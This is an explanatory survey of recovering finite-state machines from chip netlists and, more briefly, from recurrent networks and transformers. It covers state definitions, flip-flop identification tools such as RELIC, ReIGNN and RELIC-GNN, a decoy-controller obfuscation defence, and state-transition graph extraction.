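# Recovering finite-state machines from chip netlists, recurrent networks and transformers

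## State machines, circuits and networks: the concepts needed

A finite-state machine (FSM) is a system that is always in one of finitely many states, and whose next state depends only on its current state and input. Elevator controllers and network protocols are standard examples. Engineers normally start with the machine, drawn as a diagram of states and arrows, and build a device that behaves like it. Recovery is the reverse problem of finding the machine from the finished device.

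Hardware reverse engineers work from a chip's netlist, the list of its logic gates and flip-flops (one-bit memory elements) and the wires between them. They care about the control logic because, as Brunner explains in *New Perspectives on Sequential Reverse Engineering and Obfuscation* (2024), adders and multipliers are standard parts while the FSM is usually unique to the design, and because an attacker may have tampered with the chip there. Machine-learning researchers work from trained neural networks, whose weights are set by an optimisation procedure. They want to know what rule a network has learned, which is not always the one its trainers intended. In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) found that some networks with perfect training and test scores on simple languages still got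 certain strings wrong.

A chip's designer usually wrote down an FSM at some point, so there is an original to compare the recovered one with. Nobody wrote an FSM for the neural network, and the network may not implement one.

### The machine on paper

A finite-state machine (FSM) is a tuple (S, I, s0, d, O, g), where S is a finite set of states, I is a finite set of inputs, s0 is the start state, d is a transition function that maps a state and an input to the next state, O is a set of outputs, and g is an output function. The output depends only on the state in a Moore machine, written g(s), and on both the state and the current input in a Mealy machine, written g(s, x). The two kinds are named after Edward Moore and George Mealy, who described them in the mid-1950s.

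Parity is a good running example. The machine receives a stream of 0s and 1s and needs two states to track whether the number of 1s so far is even.

| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd | yes |
| odd | odd | even | no |

This machine's state-transition graph has two nodes, even and odd. Each node has an arrow labelled 0 that loops back to itself, and two arrows labelled 1 connect the nodes, one in each direction. On the input 1011, the machine starts in even, moves through odd, odd, even and odd, and ends on "no".

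The table describes a Moore machine. A Mealy version has the same states and transitions, but its output also depends on the current input bit, so the answer comes one step sooner. Brunner notes that turning a Mealy machine into a Moore machine usually adds states and transitions. But when two machines share S and d, as here, they use the same circuitry to store and update the state and differ only in their output logic.

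A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has no output function, only a set F of accepting states, and it accepts a string if reading the whole string leaves it in one of these states. For parity, F contains just "even". Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), pictured a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types in a question, presses an end button, and a light shows yes or no. They also extended d from single symbols to strings. Reading the empty string leaves the state s unchanged, and reading a string w followed by a symbol x means going from s to d(s, w) and then taking one more step on x.

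Turing machines, the usual abstract model of a computer, have an unlimited tape, which Rabin and Scott thought made them unrealistic as models of actual computers. They wrote that a real machine may have billions of internal states, but that only the finiteness of that number matters for the theory. For recovery, its size also matters a great deal, because a digital device always has some finite-state description, but it is hard to find one small enough to be informative.

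### From a description to a netlist

In hardware, parity takes one flip-flop. A flip-flop stores a bit and takes on a new value at each tick of the clock. Call the stored bit q, with 0 for even and 1 for odd, and let x be the incoming bit. The circuit is

next q = q XOR x

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output is NOT q. The XOR gate is the next-state logic, and the wire from q back into it makes a feedback path, a loop of the kind that many methods for finding state flip-flops look for. Larger controllers have the same layout. A block of gates computes d, a row of flip-flops on a common clock holds the state, and a second block of gates computes g.

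Designers usually write a state machine in a hardware description language such as Verilog rather than draw its circuit. The description is often a list of cases (in this state, on this input, go to that state). A logic synthesis program translates it into a netlist of gates and flip-flops from a technology library, the catalogue of cells available for the chip. Later steps add test circuitry, place the cells and route the wires.

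The open-source synthesis program Yosys can find a state machine in a design and change how its states are encoded. According to YosysHQ's *FSM handling*, it first searches for a multi-bit register whose next value comes from a tree of multiplexers (switches that pass on one of several inputs) with only constants or the register's old value at its leaves. The register's current value must go only into that tree and into comparisons with constants. Yosys then builds a transition table by fixing the register to each state in turn and evaluating the logic. Where the result depends on a control input with no value yet, it tries both 0 and 1. After some simplification, it can give the states new bit patterns and map the state machine back to flip-flops and gates.

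This idea of a state machine is much narrower than the mathematical one. The search skips a counter because its next value comes from an adder, and it skips the parity circuit because that circuit has only one bit. Both are FSMs by the definition above. Even in the forward direction, where the source code is available, someone had to decide what counts as a state machine.

Designers must also choose which bit pattern represents each state. Binary encoding numbers the states, so n states need log2(n) flip-flops, rounded up. One-hot encoding gives each state its own flip-flop, and exactly one of them is set to 1 at any time. Gray encoding orders the codes so that neighbours differ in a single bit. Sixteen states take four flip-flops in binary and sixteen in one-hot, but one-hot encoding needs simpler logic around the register, which often makes the whole circuit smaller and faster. Designers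 often let the software choose the encoding. Altera's Quartus defaults to binary for fewer than five states, one-hot for five to 49, and Gray for 50 or more, according to Altera's *syn_encoding Verilog HDL Synthesis Attribute*. AMD's Vivado chooses by heuristics, according to *FSM_ENCODING* (2023).

EDACafe's *12.7 Finite-State Machine Synthesis*, a textbook chapter on chip design, puts one small machine through a synthesizer three times. The machine cycles through four states in the order S1, S4, S2, S3, and outputs 0 in S1 and 1 everywhere else. Tracing the gates of the three netlists gives these codes:

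| Encoding | Flip-flops | S1 | S4 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 4 | 0001 | 1000 | 0010 | 0100 |
| Binary | 2 | 00 | 11 | 10 | 01 |
| First bit doubles as the output | 3 | 0?? | 110 | 100 | 101 |

The one-hot netlist is a ring of four flip-flops plus one gate for the output. The binary netlist has two flip-flops and two gates, and doesn't look like a ring. In the three-bit version, the question marks mean "either value", so four bit patterns stand for S1. Someone who had only the netlists would see three circuits with different numbers of flip-flops and would have to work out that they implement the same machine.

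That toy example has at most four flip-flops, all of which hold state. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) recovered the netlist of a programmable chip that controls haptic feedback in the iPhone 7. They counted 5,046 gates, including 1,342 flip-flops. Synthesis had removed the module hierarchy, as well as the data types that showed which bits belonged to one number and in what order. Optimisation can merge logic across module boundaries and duplicate whole subcircuits, so similar operations in the source can look very different in the netlist. *Highway to HAL* (2019), which introduced a software framework for netlist analysis, points out that descriptive names are also lost. Reverse engineers call what remains a "sea of gates", a term that Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) also use in *SoK*, their survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering.

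The worst loss for anyone recovering an FSM is the distinction between control and data. The source code clearly distinguishes a controller's state from a 16-bit number passing through the chip, but in the netlist both are flip-flops. *ReIGNN* (Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo, 2021) defines a state register as a memory element that stores one bit of an FSM's encoded state, and a data register as any other memory element. Applying this definition requires already knowing where the FSM is. If an analyst instead treats every flip-flop in the iPhone chip as state, the flip-flops alone allow 2^1342 combinations.

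### Networks as state machines

A recurrent neural network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state before the network reads symbol x(t), and training sets the parameters of f. In the oldest common design, the Elman network, f multiplies the symbol's vector by one weight matrix and the hidden state by another, adds the two products and a constant vector, and applies tanh to each entry, which keeps it between −1 and 1. A classifier then takes the hidden state and outputs yes or no.

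Such a recurrent network has the form of a DFA, with a start state, a transition function and a verdict for each state, but Weiss and colleagues describe it as a deterministic, though possibly infinite, automaton. On a computer the hidden state has finitely many possible values, but a hundred 32-bit numbers have 2^3200 bit patterns, which is too many for the finiteness to help, as with the full state space of the iPhone chip.

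Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, keep a separate vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the string. A fixed number of layers update each vector using information from earlier positions. No single state vector passes from one symbol to the next, so it is less obvious where to look for a state than in a recurrent network.

### How many states a behaviour needs

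We can count the states a behaviour requires without opening the device. Two input histories u and v are Myhill-Nerode equivalent if, for every string z, the device accepts u followed by z exactly when it accepts v followed by z. For parity, 0 and 11 are equivalent, since each contains an even number of 1s and any continuation affects both alike. The histories 0 and 1 are not equivalent, since the device accepts only one of them when z is empty. Every history falls into one of these two classes, so parity requires two states.

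Rabin and Scott, simplifying a theorem of Anil Nerode's, showed that some DFA recognises a set of strings if and only if this relation has finitely many classes. Two histories that lead a DFA to the same state must be equivalent, so a DFA with r states allows at most r classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a DFA. It starts in the class of the empty string, and on symbol x it moves from the class of u to the class of ux. The next state doesn't depend on which u is chosen from the class, because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same symbol follows both. This DFA is minimal, and any other DFA of the same size that recognises the same strings is a relabelled copy of it.

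Some behaviours have no DFA, such as accepting only strings made of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s. The histories 0, 00, 000 and so on each need a different number of 1s to finish, so no two are equivalent and there are infinitely many classes. Some recurrent architectures can count, as Weiss and colleagues note, so a DFA may be unable to represent what such a network has learned.

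A device can also have more states than its behaviour needs. Suppose a circuit counts 1s modulo 4 in two flip-flops, a low bit and a high bit, and answers "yes" when the count is even:

next low = low XOR x

next high = high XOR (low AND x)

A DFA that checks parity by counting modulo 4 has four states, but counts 0 and 2 give the same answers for any further input, and so do counts 1 and 3. Merging each pair gives the minimal DFA, the two-state parity machine.

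### When the small machine is a faithful account of the large one

Myhill-Nerode classes concern behaviour only. A claim that a particular circuit or network *implements* a particular FSM also has to connect the FSM's states with what is inside. An abstraction map A does this by assigning each detailed state h of the system (a pattern of bits, a vector of numbers) to a state A(h) of the proposed FSM. The FSM is faithful under A if

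A(f(h, x)) = d(A(h), x)

for every reachable h and every input x, where f is the system's own update, and if the system's output at h always equals the FSM's output at A(h). The system's start must also map to s0. On the left, the system takes a step and A translates the result. On the right, A translates first and the FSM takes the step. If the two agree for every single step, they agree for strings of any length, since each step begins from a matched pair and ends in one.

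The one-flip-flop parity circuit passes the test with A(0) = even and A(1) = odd. An input of 0 leaves both q and the FSM's state unchanged, while an input of 1 flips q and moves the FSM to the other state. The transitions therefore match for all four combinations of state and input, and so do the outputs.

If A keeps only the low bit of the modulo-4 counter, the parity machine is faithful, because the next low bit depends only on the current low bit and x. If A keeps only the high bit, no function d of the high bit and x can always give the next high bit. When the high bit is 0 and a 1 arrives, the next high bit equals the current low bit, which A has discarded. An analyst who had chosen the high bit as the state would have to add the low bit to the state or treat it as an external input.

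The four-state description of this counter, in which each pair of bits is its own state, is also faithful. The equation always holds if A merges no states, or if it merges all of them into one state that steps to itself. Only the requirement of equal outputs rules out the one-state description, so which descriptions are acceptable depends on which signals count as outputs. If the high bit also drives another part of the chip and the analyst counts that wire as an output, the two-state machine is no longer good enough.

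A faithful FSM only has to cover the circuit's reachable states. In the textbook's three-bit encoding, all four patterns that stand for S1 correctly step to 110, the code for S4. The pattern 111 has no assigned state. The gates make it output 1 and step to 000, just as S3 does, but the FSM can omit it because the cycle never reaches 111.

For a network, A has to sort a continuum. Take a made-up network whose hidden state is a single number, starting at 0.5, with

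f(h, x) = tanh(3(1 − 2x)h)

An input of 0 keeps the sign of h and an input of 1 reverses it. The size of h also changes, from 0.5 to about 0.905, then 0.991, then 0.995, so in exact arithmetic the network never returns to an earlier value. If A maps positive numbers to "even" and negative ones to "odd", and the classifier answers "yes" when h is positive, the two-state machine is still exactly faithful to the network, even though the network has infinitely many reachable states.

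Suppose the update becomes f(h, x) = (1 − 2x)h + 0.01, with h starting at 1 and the same A and classifier. Each 1 still reverses the sign of h, but every step then adds 0.01 to h. This network answers correctly on every string of fewer than 100 symbols. On a single 1 followed by a hundred 0s, however, h rises from −0.99 to above zero, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes" without a second 1.

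## Finding the flip-flops that hold the state

To recover a state machine from a netlist, an analyst first has to decide which flip-flops hold its state. Only heuristics exist for this step, while exact methods exist for the later steps of collecting the gates that feed those flip-flops and computing the transitions. Brunner therefore judges a whole recovery by how well the flip-flops were chosen.

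If the analyst misses a state flip-flop, the next state depends on a bit that the model lacks, as with the modulo-4 counter when the abstraction map kept only the high bit. Each data flip-flop included by mistake can double the number of states, and twenty of them can multiply it by a million. Brunner considers missing a state flip-flop the worse error. An oversized machine is slow to extract and hard to read, but it still contains the real one.

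Identifying state flip-flops is heuristic because only the source code separates control from data. Brunner counts a flip-flop as a state flip-flop if the source code uses it to define the machine's states, and other benchmark studies also take their answer keys from the source. With only a netlist, identification tools must rely on features that controllers usually have because of how engineers write them and how synthesis programs translate them.

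### Loops and shared signals

The oldest way to identify state flip-flops is to look for feedback paths. In a 2001 patent, *Methods and apparatuses for automatic extraction of finite state machines*, McElvain picked out flip-flops whose output leads back to their own input through gates alone. A machine's next state normally depends on its current state, so a state bit should have such a loop.

Many data flip-flops have one too. Consider a register bit p that takes in a new bit a when a load signal is on and otherwise keeps its old value:

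next p = (load AND a) OR (hold AND p)

Here hold is the inverse of load. The term "hold AND p" feeds p back into itself through gates alone, even if p is just one bit of a 32-bit number passing through the chip.

The cue also misses some real state flip-flops. Brunner traced one case in b11, a small benchmark circuit whose controller has nine states with the codes 0000 to 1000. The leading bit is 1 only in state 1000. States 1000 and 0000 both always move to 0001, so the next-state logic doesn't need the leading bit to tell them apart, and the synthesis program left it out of that logic. The only loop from that flip-flop back to itself runs through flip-flops outside the machine. Brunner found that only 13 of 22 benchmark designs have a gates-only loop for every state flip-flop and a gates-only path, in at least one direction, between every two of them.

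Shared signals also help identify the flip-flops that hold the state. The bits of a state register change together, so they usually share a clock, a reset and an enable signal, which controls whether a flip-flop stores a new value. Shi, Ting and colleagues published an early extraction method in 2010 that groups flip-flops by their enable signals.

Such grouping can work better when a chip is synthesised with clock gating, which saves power by switching off the clock to registers that don't need to change. As a side effect, clock gating tends to give the flip-flops of one register a clock wire of their own. Xu and Pagliarini (2026), in *Layout and Dataflow Analysis*, tested two programs that sort flip-flops into registers of all kinds. DANA, an established tool, uses clock wires and the connections between flip-flops. Their own tool, LADA, also uses the position of each cell on the chip.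 They scored the groups against the registers in the source code with normalised mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match. On nine designs with clock gating, DANA averaged 0.86 and LADA 0.95. Without clock gating, the averages for the same designs fell to 0.56 and 0.65.

Strongly connected components (SCCs) extend the feedback idea from one flip-flop to a group. In a graph whose nodes are gates and flip-flops and whose arrows are wires, an SCC is a maximal set of nodes in which every node can reach every other. Tarjan's algorithm finds all of them in a single pass through the netlist. In most controllers each state bit can eventually affect every other, so the state flip-flops are in one SCC, often along with some data registers.

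Any method that requires state bits to be mutually reachable misses some of them. One of Brunner's benchmarks has a trap state, which the machine can leave only through a reset, and the bit for that state influences no other state bit. In altor32_lite, a small processor, no other state bit influences the bit for the reset state.

Shi and colleagues also discarded candidate flip-flops that did not reach any control input, such as the select line of a multiplexer or the enable input of a register. A controller controls the flow of data, so its bits should reach such inputs. This filter removes many data flip-flops with accidental loops, but it requires recognising control inputs in the netlist.

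### Measuring influence and control

Fyrbiak, Wallat and colleagues, in *On the Difficulty of FSM-based Hardware Obfuscation*, combined all of these cues in 2018. They worked on netlists from FPGAs, programmable chips that implement logic in small lookup tables. An FPGA netlist may have no multiplexer gates to search for, so they needed a more general measure of control. Their topological analysis runs as follows:

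1. Group flip-flops that share their clock, enable, set and reset signals.
2. Remove flip-flops that lie in no SCC with more than two nodes, and split any group that spans several SCCs.
3. Remove flip-flops without a gates-only feedback path.
4. Remove flip-flops that have too little mutual influence with the rest of their group, and groups of only one flip-flop.
5. Remove groups that control nothing.

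For step 4, let R be a group of flip-flops. For each flip-flop r in R, let I(r) be the set of flip-flops in R that r influences and D(r) the set that r depends on. The influence/dependence metric is

sum over r of |I(r) ∩ D(r)|, divided by |R|²

The metric equals 1 if every flip-flop in the group influences and depends on every flip-flop in the group, including itself. In the modulo-4 counter, the low bit influences both bits but depends only on itself, while the high bit depends on both but influences only itself. For each bit, the set of bits it influences and the set it depends on share only the bit itself, so the metric is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The analysis removes any flip-flop whose two sets share at most one member, so it removes both bits of the counter.

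The control-behaviour metric in step 5 measures how much a state signal affects the logic between a candidate group and the rest of the chip. The program reduces that logic to a minimal OR of AND clauses and computes the fraction of clauses that the signal affects. If an output is (s AND a) OR (s AND b) OR c, then s affects two of three clauses and scores 0.67. The program discards a group if all its control signals score 0.

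Several candidates usually survive, and Fyrbiak and colleagues intended the two metrics partly to help a person choose among them. Counters are a recurring problem. The plain modulo-4 counter fails, but a counter that restarts at some limit can pass, because its high bits may then influence its low ones. The program can rule out such a counter only after computing its transitions and finding that it goes through the same sequence of states whatever the input.

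### State bits as the odd ones out

Another approach is to compare the input logic of different flip-flops. If a chip multiplies 64-bit numbers, the 64 flip-flops that hold the result have similar input logic, because the circuit treats each bit in much the same way. A controller's transitions are specific to the application, so each state bit tends to have input logic unlike anything else on the chip. In 2016, Meade, Jin and colleagues used this idea in a program called RELIC, which they presented in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*. They wanted to find malicious additions to chips as well as intended controllers, so RELIC compares a netlist's flip-flops with each other and uses no library of known circuits.

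RELIC first rewrites the netlist with only AND gates, OR gates and inverters, and merges neighbouring gates where it can, so that similar functions end up with similar structures. It then gives each pair of flip-flops a similarity score between 0 and 1 by working backwards through the gates that feed them, down to a maximum depth d:

- If the two gates under comparison are of different types, the score is 0.
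- If the depth has run out, the score is the smaller number of inputs divided by the larger.
- Otherwise, RELIC scores every input of one gate against every input of the other, one level deeper. It links two inputs if their score reaches a threshold T1, then pairs off as many linked inputs as it can without using any input twice. The score is the number of pairs divided by the larger number of inputs.

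Two flip-flops count as similar if their score exceeds a second threshold, T2. A flip-flop that is similar to more than T3 others is classified as data, and the rest are candidates for state.

As a made-up example, take two bits p and q of the load-and-hold register above. Each has an OR of two AND gates, and each AND gate has two inputs. Let s be a state bit with an OR of three AND gates, which have two, three and four inputs. With d = 1, each AND gate of p scores 2/2, 2/3 and 2/4 against those of s. The result depends on the thresholds:

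| Thresholds | p against q | p against s |
|---|---|---|
| T1 = 0.7, T2 = 0.8 | 2/2, similar | 1/3, not similar |
| T1 = 0.4, T2 = 0.5 | 2/2, similar | 2/3, similar |

With T1 at 0.7, only the two-input gate of s links to anything, so one pair forms. With T1 at 0.4, everything links and two pairs form. If p belongs to a 16-bit register, s has sixteen similar partners at 0.4, and RELIC labels s as data.

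The choice of thresholds also affects RELIC's results on real designs. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues ran RELIC with three settings from the literature on an encryption circuit with 2,994 flip-flops, 15 of which hold the state. With one setting, RELIC found 12 to 15 of the state flip-flops, depending on how the circuit had been synthesised, but also wrongly flagged 55 to 71 data flip-flops. With the other two settings, it found no state flip-flops. An analyst with an unknown chip has no known state flip-flops to tune the settings against. Xu and Pagliarini name these hand-set parameters, especially the depth, as the main limitation of RELIC and its descendants.

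Meade and colleagues' own results look better, but they adjusted the parameters for at least one difficult chip. RELIC found every state flip-flop in their test netlists. It classified all 3,968 flip-flops in an AES encryption circuit correctly in four minutes, and was 95.3% accurate on a 32-bit RSA circuit. On a serial-port circuit with 59 flip-flops, its accuracy fell to 79.6% because it flagged about a third of them as state when only a tenth were. Meade and colleagues attributed this to the circuit's design, which joins two independent modules and so produced chance similarities that distorted the scores. Accuracy is also a lenient measure for this task, since a program that labels everything as data is 99.6% accurate on a chip with 3 state flip-flops among 850.

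RELIC compares every pair of flip-flops, which takes 8.7 million comparisons for a benchmark with 4,172 flip-flops. Brunner and two colleagues reduced that number in 2019 with fastRELIC, which sorts flip-flops into groups as it goes and compares each new one with a single member of each group. This assumes that a flip-flop similar to one member is similar to all. fastRELIC also compares each circuit with the inverse of the other and keeps the higher score, so that a bit and its complement aren't scored as unrelated. It treats flip-flops in small groups as candidates for state and discards those without a feedback path.

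Brunner ran fastRELIC on 21 designs with the same setting. It found every state flip-flop in 17 designs. It also mislabeled data flip-flops as state flip-flops in 17 designs, often more of them than there were real state flip-flops. It did worst on a memory controller, missing 51 of 66 state flip-flops. This cue may be less reliable for large controllers in general, since a machine with dozens of state bits is more likely to contain bits with similar logic.

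RELIC-FUN, which Geist, Meade and colleagues published in 2020, compares what the logic computes instead of how its gates are connected. From each flip-flop's input logic, it cuts out a piece that has at least a chosen number of inputs. Two pieces match if they have the same number of inputs and some reordering of the inputs makes their outputs agree for every combination of 0s and 1s. Two pieces can therefore match even if synthesis built them from different gates. But the match must be exact, so two functions that are nearly the same don't count as a partial match.

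Similarity and loops can also be combined. In a procedure that Brunner calls RELIC-Tarjan, a later version of RELIC scores how likely each flip-flop is to hold state, and the analyst takes the whole SCC around the flip-flop with the highest score. Judged by misses first and false alarms second, RELIC-Tarjan did better than fastRELIC on eleven of the 21 designs and worse on six. However, the result depends entirely on which flip-flop scores highest. On an AES circuit, that flip-flop was in the wrong SCC, and the procedure returned 720 flip-flops, none of which held state.

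Brunner also tried the reverse order, running fastRELIC first and then removing candidates until all the remaining ones could reach each other. In three of the designs, this removed every false positive and kept every state flip-flop. In two others, the candidates included a larger group of interconnected flip-flops that held no state, so the procedure kept that group and removed every state flip-flop.

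### Learned classifiers

Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues built ReIGNN to avoid hand-set similarity thresholds. It is a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node of a graph by repeatedly mixing in the vectors of its neighbours. It starts with 26 numbers for each gate or flip-flop, which describe its type, its number of inputs and outputs, the types of gate around it, and how central it is in the netlist. One measure of centrality is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through this one, and another is the sum of 1/distance to every other node. Both should be high for state flip-flops, because a controller sends signals across the whole chip. After three rounds of mixing, a classifier labels each flip-flop as state or data. A final check changes a state label to data if the flip-flop has no feedback loop or lies outside every strongly connected component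 (SCC).

Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues tested ReIGNN on ten designs. They synthesised each under four sets of constraints, with both one-hot and binary encodings, which gave 80 netlists. They always tested the network on a design it had not trained on. On average, ReIGNN found 97.7% of state flip-flops. Its balanced accuracy, which averages that rate with the share of data flip-flops labelled correctly, was 96.5%, compared with at most 86.6% for RELIC. Training took about 8,500 seconds on average, and labelling a new netlist took one second.

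The final check on loops raised balanced accuracy from 63% to 95.3% for one small design. It couldn't help with a serial-port circuit, where balanced accuracy stayed near 75% because ReIGNN labelled the counters' flip-flops as state. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues concede that a counter is an FSM, but their answer key lists its flip-flops as data.

*RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) returns to RELIC's idea of finding flip-flops without lookalikes, but uses a neural network to compare them. The program traces the gates up to six levels behind each flip-flop, stopping early if it meets another flip-flop. It describes each gate by its type and its numbers of inputs and outputs. The network learns, without labels, to compress this description and reconstruct it. The program then groups flip-flops whose compressed values are almost equal and classifies those in groups of fewer than four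 as state flip-flops, on the assumption that data words are at least four bits wide.

RELIC-GNN found every state flip-flop in 19 designs, but its average precision, the share of flagged flip-flops that hold state, was only 30.49%. The largest design had 113,432 flip-flops, of which ten held state. RELIC-GNN finished it in 16 hours, while Pan and colleagues' versions of fastRELIC and ReIGNN had no result after 24. Its precision on that design was 0.58%, so it must have flagged about 1,700 flip-flops to find those ten. That is a useful shortlist, but nobody could extract a readable state machine from it.

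The two studies report very different numbers of false alarms for ReIGNN. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues reported about ten on their AES circuit with one-hot encoding. Pan and colleagues measured a precision of 2.81% on a similar AES circuit with 14 state flip-flops, which means nearly 500 false alarms. Pan and colleagues used a different cell library and wrote their own version of ReIGNN because they couldn't obtain the original, and either difference may explain the gap. Results in this field are often hard to reproduce. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers they surveyed.

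### Decoy state machines

In all of these tests the designer had made no attempt to hide the controller. *Hardware Honeypot* (Brunner, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests a defence that hides it by adding a decoy state machine with the usual features of a controller and redesigning the real one so that it lacks some of them.

The decoy, or honeypot, runs on the chip's real clock, reset and inputs, but its outputs only appear to control something. In some tests, Brunner and colleagues copied the source code of the real controller and changed its transitions or outputs. In others, they added one standard machine with five state bits, built to have the loops, mutual influence and control behaviour that the topological analysis checks for.

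To defeat the dissimilarity cue, they gave the real state bits lookalikes. The controller of fpSqrt, a square-root circuit, has three states with the codes 00, 01 and 10. With five extra copies of each bit, the codes grow to twelve bits:

| Original code | New code |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000000 000000 |
| 01 | 000000 111111 |
| 10 | 111111 000000 |

The synthesis program normally merges identical flip-flops, so the designer has to turn merging off. Each state flip-flop then has five others with nearly the same input logic, like a bit in a data word. This is sometimes not enough against RELIC-Tarjan, because a high score for any flip-flop in the controller's SCC still leads the analyst to the state bits. Brunner and colleagues therefore also copied the bits of counters in the same SCC where necessary.

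To defeat the feedback cue, they removed the gates-only loop from one state flip-flop. This is easy in a one-hot machine, because each bit is 1 exactly when all the others are 0. Wherever the flip-flop's output would feed back into its own input, the designer can compute the same value from the other bits. For binary codes, they added dummy transitions that make one bit of the next state independent of that bit's current value, much as synthesis had done by chance in b11.

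RELIC-Tarjan chose the decoy in all six designs on which Brunner and colleagues tested it. They also ran the topological analysis on four designs where it had originally found every state flip-flop. After the changes it found all the decoy's state flip-flops in each design, but only some of the real ones:

| Design | Real state flip-flops found |
|---|---|
| uart (two machines) | 1 of 2, and 2 of 3 |
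| mem_interface | 0 of 7 |
| siphash | 7 of 8 |
| picorv32 (one of its machines) | 3 of 4 |

Brunner and colleagues count every row as a success for the defence because the analyst doesn't recover the complete set of flip-flops. That seems generous for siphash and picorv32. Both machines are one-hot, so an analyst who noticed the encoding could work out the missing bit from the seven of eight, or three of four, already found. However, Brunner and colleagues also made the test harder for the defence by relaxing the last step of the topological analysis, because the defence "worked too easily" against the stricter version.

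The redesigned controllers go through the same states and produce the same outputs as before, so by the test in the previous section they implement the same machines. Only the cues have changed. Loops through gates alone and one-of-a-kind input logic are common in ordinary designs, but a controller can work without them. The decoy is a real FSM, and the identification tools are right to report one, but they mistake its role in the chip, which none of the cues establishes. The experiment did not include the learned classifiers, but RELIC-GNN looks vulnerable as well, because five extra copies put each state bit in a group of about six, above RELIC-GNN's limit of four.

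Loosening the cues would not help much. Brunner and colleagues expect that a tool tolerant enough to catch a disguised controller would flag far more data flip-flops, and precision is already poor on undisguised chips. Two other countermeasures look more promising: an analyst who suspects the trick could resynthesise the netlist to merge the copies, or extract several candidate machines instead of one. Extracting several increases the work only in proportion to the number of candidates, but the analyst still has to tell the real controller from a plausible fake. The defence assumes that the analyst has no specification and no suitable inputs for simulating the chip.

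The designers had an advantage in these tests because they knew which tools they had to beat. For some chips, they rebuilt the decoy until it outscored the real controller. Copying bits to hide the controller increased cell area by 51% on average, and removing a feedback path increased it by 8%. Brunner and colleagues expect both increases to be smaller on large commercial chips, where the controller is usually a small part of the chip.

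## Reconstructing the state-transition graph

Once an analyst has chosen the state flip-flops and knows what they hold at reset, a program can compute the state-transition graph. It collects the gates that feed those flip-flops, turns them into Boolean functions, and evaluates the functions in every state reachable from reset. In the simplest version, each extra input doubles the number of evaluations per state.

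Consider a made-up controller with two flip-flops, q1 and q0, and two inputs, s (start) and d (done). Both flip-flops hold 0 at reset. The gates compute

next q0 = (NOT q1 AND NOT q0 AND s) OR (NOT q1 AND q0 AND NOT d)

next q1 = NOT q1 AND q0 AND d

### Cutting out the next-state logic

To get these functions from a netlist, a program starts at the data input of each state flip-flop and traces backwards through the gates, stopping at chip inputs and flip-flop outputs. Geist, Meade and colleagues (2023) describe a tool called RECUT that does this in *Improving FSM State Enumeration Performance for Hardware Security with RECUT and REFSM-SAT*. Where the trace stops at the output of a state flip-flop, that signal is part of the current state. Every other signal where it stops, including the output of any data flip-flop, counts as an input that can take either value.

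The walk visits each gate once, so it is fast even on large netlists. RECUT took at most 0.13 seconds on each of eleven test netlists. It reduced an 8051 microcontroller from 10,408 gates to 857, and an RSA encryption circuit from 3,967 to 92.

Some earlier definitions keep only the gates on a path from one state flip-flop to another, which can be too few. In the example, they leave out the inverter that computes NOT d, because neither q1 nor q0 feeds it. Without the inverter, d and NOT d look like two independent inputs. The recovered graph can then include two transitions from q1 q0 = 01 that the real circuit can't make, one to 11 when both inputs are 1 and one to 00 when both are 0. Geist and colleagues warn that leaving out such gates can lead an analyst to misread what the machine is for.

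### Searching from reset

Fyrbiak and colleagues find the states with a breadth-first search:

1. Put the reset state on a list of known states and in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue. For every possible setting of the inputs, evaluate the functions and record the transition.
3. If a transition leads to a state that is not on the list, add that state to the list and the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

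In the example, the search starts with 00. Its four evaluations give 00 twice and 01 twice, so 01 joins the queue. From 01 the search finds 10, and from 10 it finds only 00, which it already knows. The queue is then empty after 12 evaluations:

| Current code | s=0, d=0 | s=0, d=1 | s=1, d=0 | s=1, d=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (idle) | 00 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 (run) | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 (finish) | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |

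An analyst would have to supply the names "idle", "run" and "finish" after reading the table. The controller stays in idle until s is 1, stays in run until d is 1, and then passes through finish back to idle. It never reaches state 11, because next q1 is 1 only when q1 is 0 and q0 and d are both 1, and in that case next q0 is 0.

The search adds each reachable state to the queue once and, with i input bits, evaluates the functions 2^i times for that state. If S is the set of reachable states, the total is |S| × 2^i evaluations. The number of flip-flops affects this total only through |S|, so a 16-state controller takes the same number of evaluations in one-hot encoding as in binary.

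Fyrbiak and colleagues store each function as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flow chart that tests one variable at a time in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. The diagram for next q1 tests q1, then q0, then d, and stops as soon as the result is certain. Each evaluation is therefore quick, but their search still goes through all 2^i input settings. The netlist framework in *Highway to HAL* includes a version of this search and saves the result as a graph that standard software can draw. The framework's developers recommend the search for "reasonably bounded" machines.

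### Skipping inputs that don't matter

Many of the 12 evaluations were unnecessary, because d has no effect in idle and neither input has any effect in finish. Meade, Zhang and Jin (2016), in *Netlist Reverse Engineering for High-Level Functionality Reconstruction*, introduced REFSM, a tool that avoids such evaluations by leaving the inputs open at first and fixing them one at a time until the next state is certain. It can cover the example with five cases: s = 0 and s = 1 in idle, d = 0 and d = 1 in run, and a single case in finish. Each case also gives the condition to write on an arrow of the graph.

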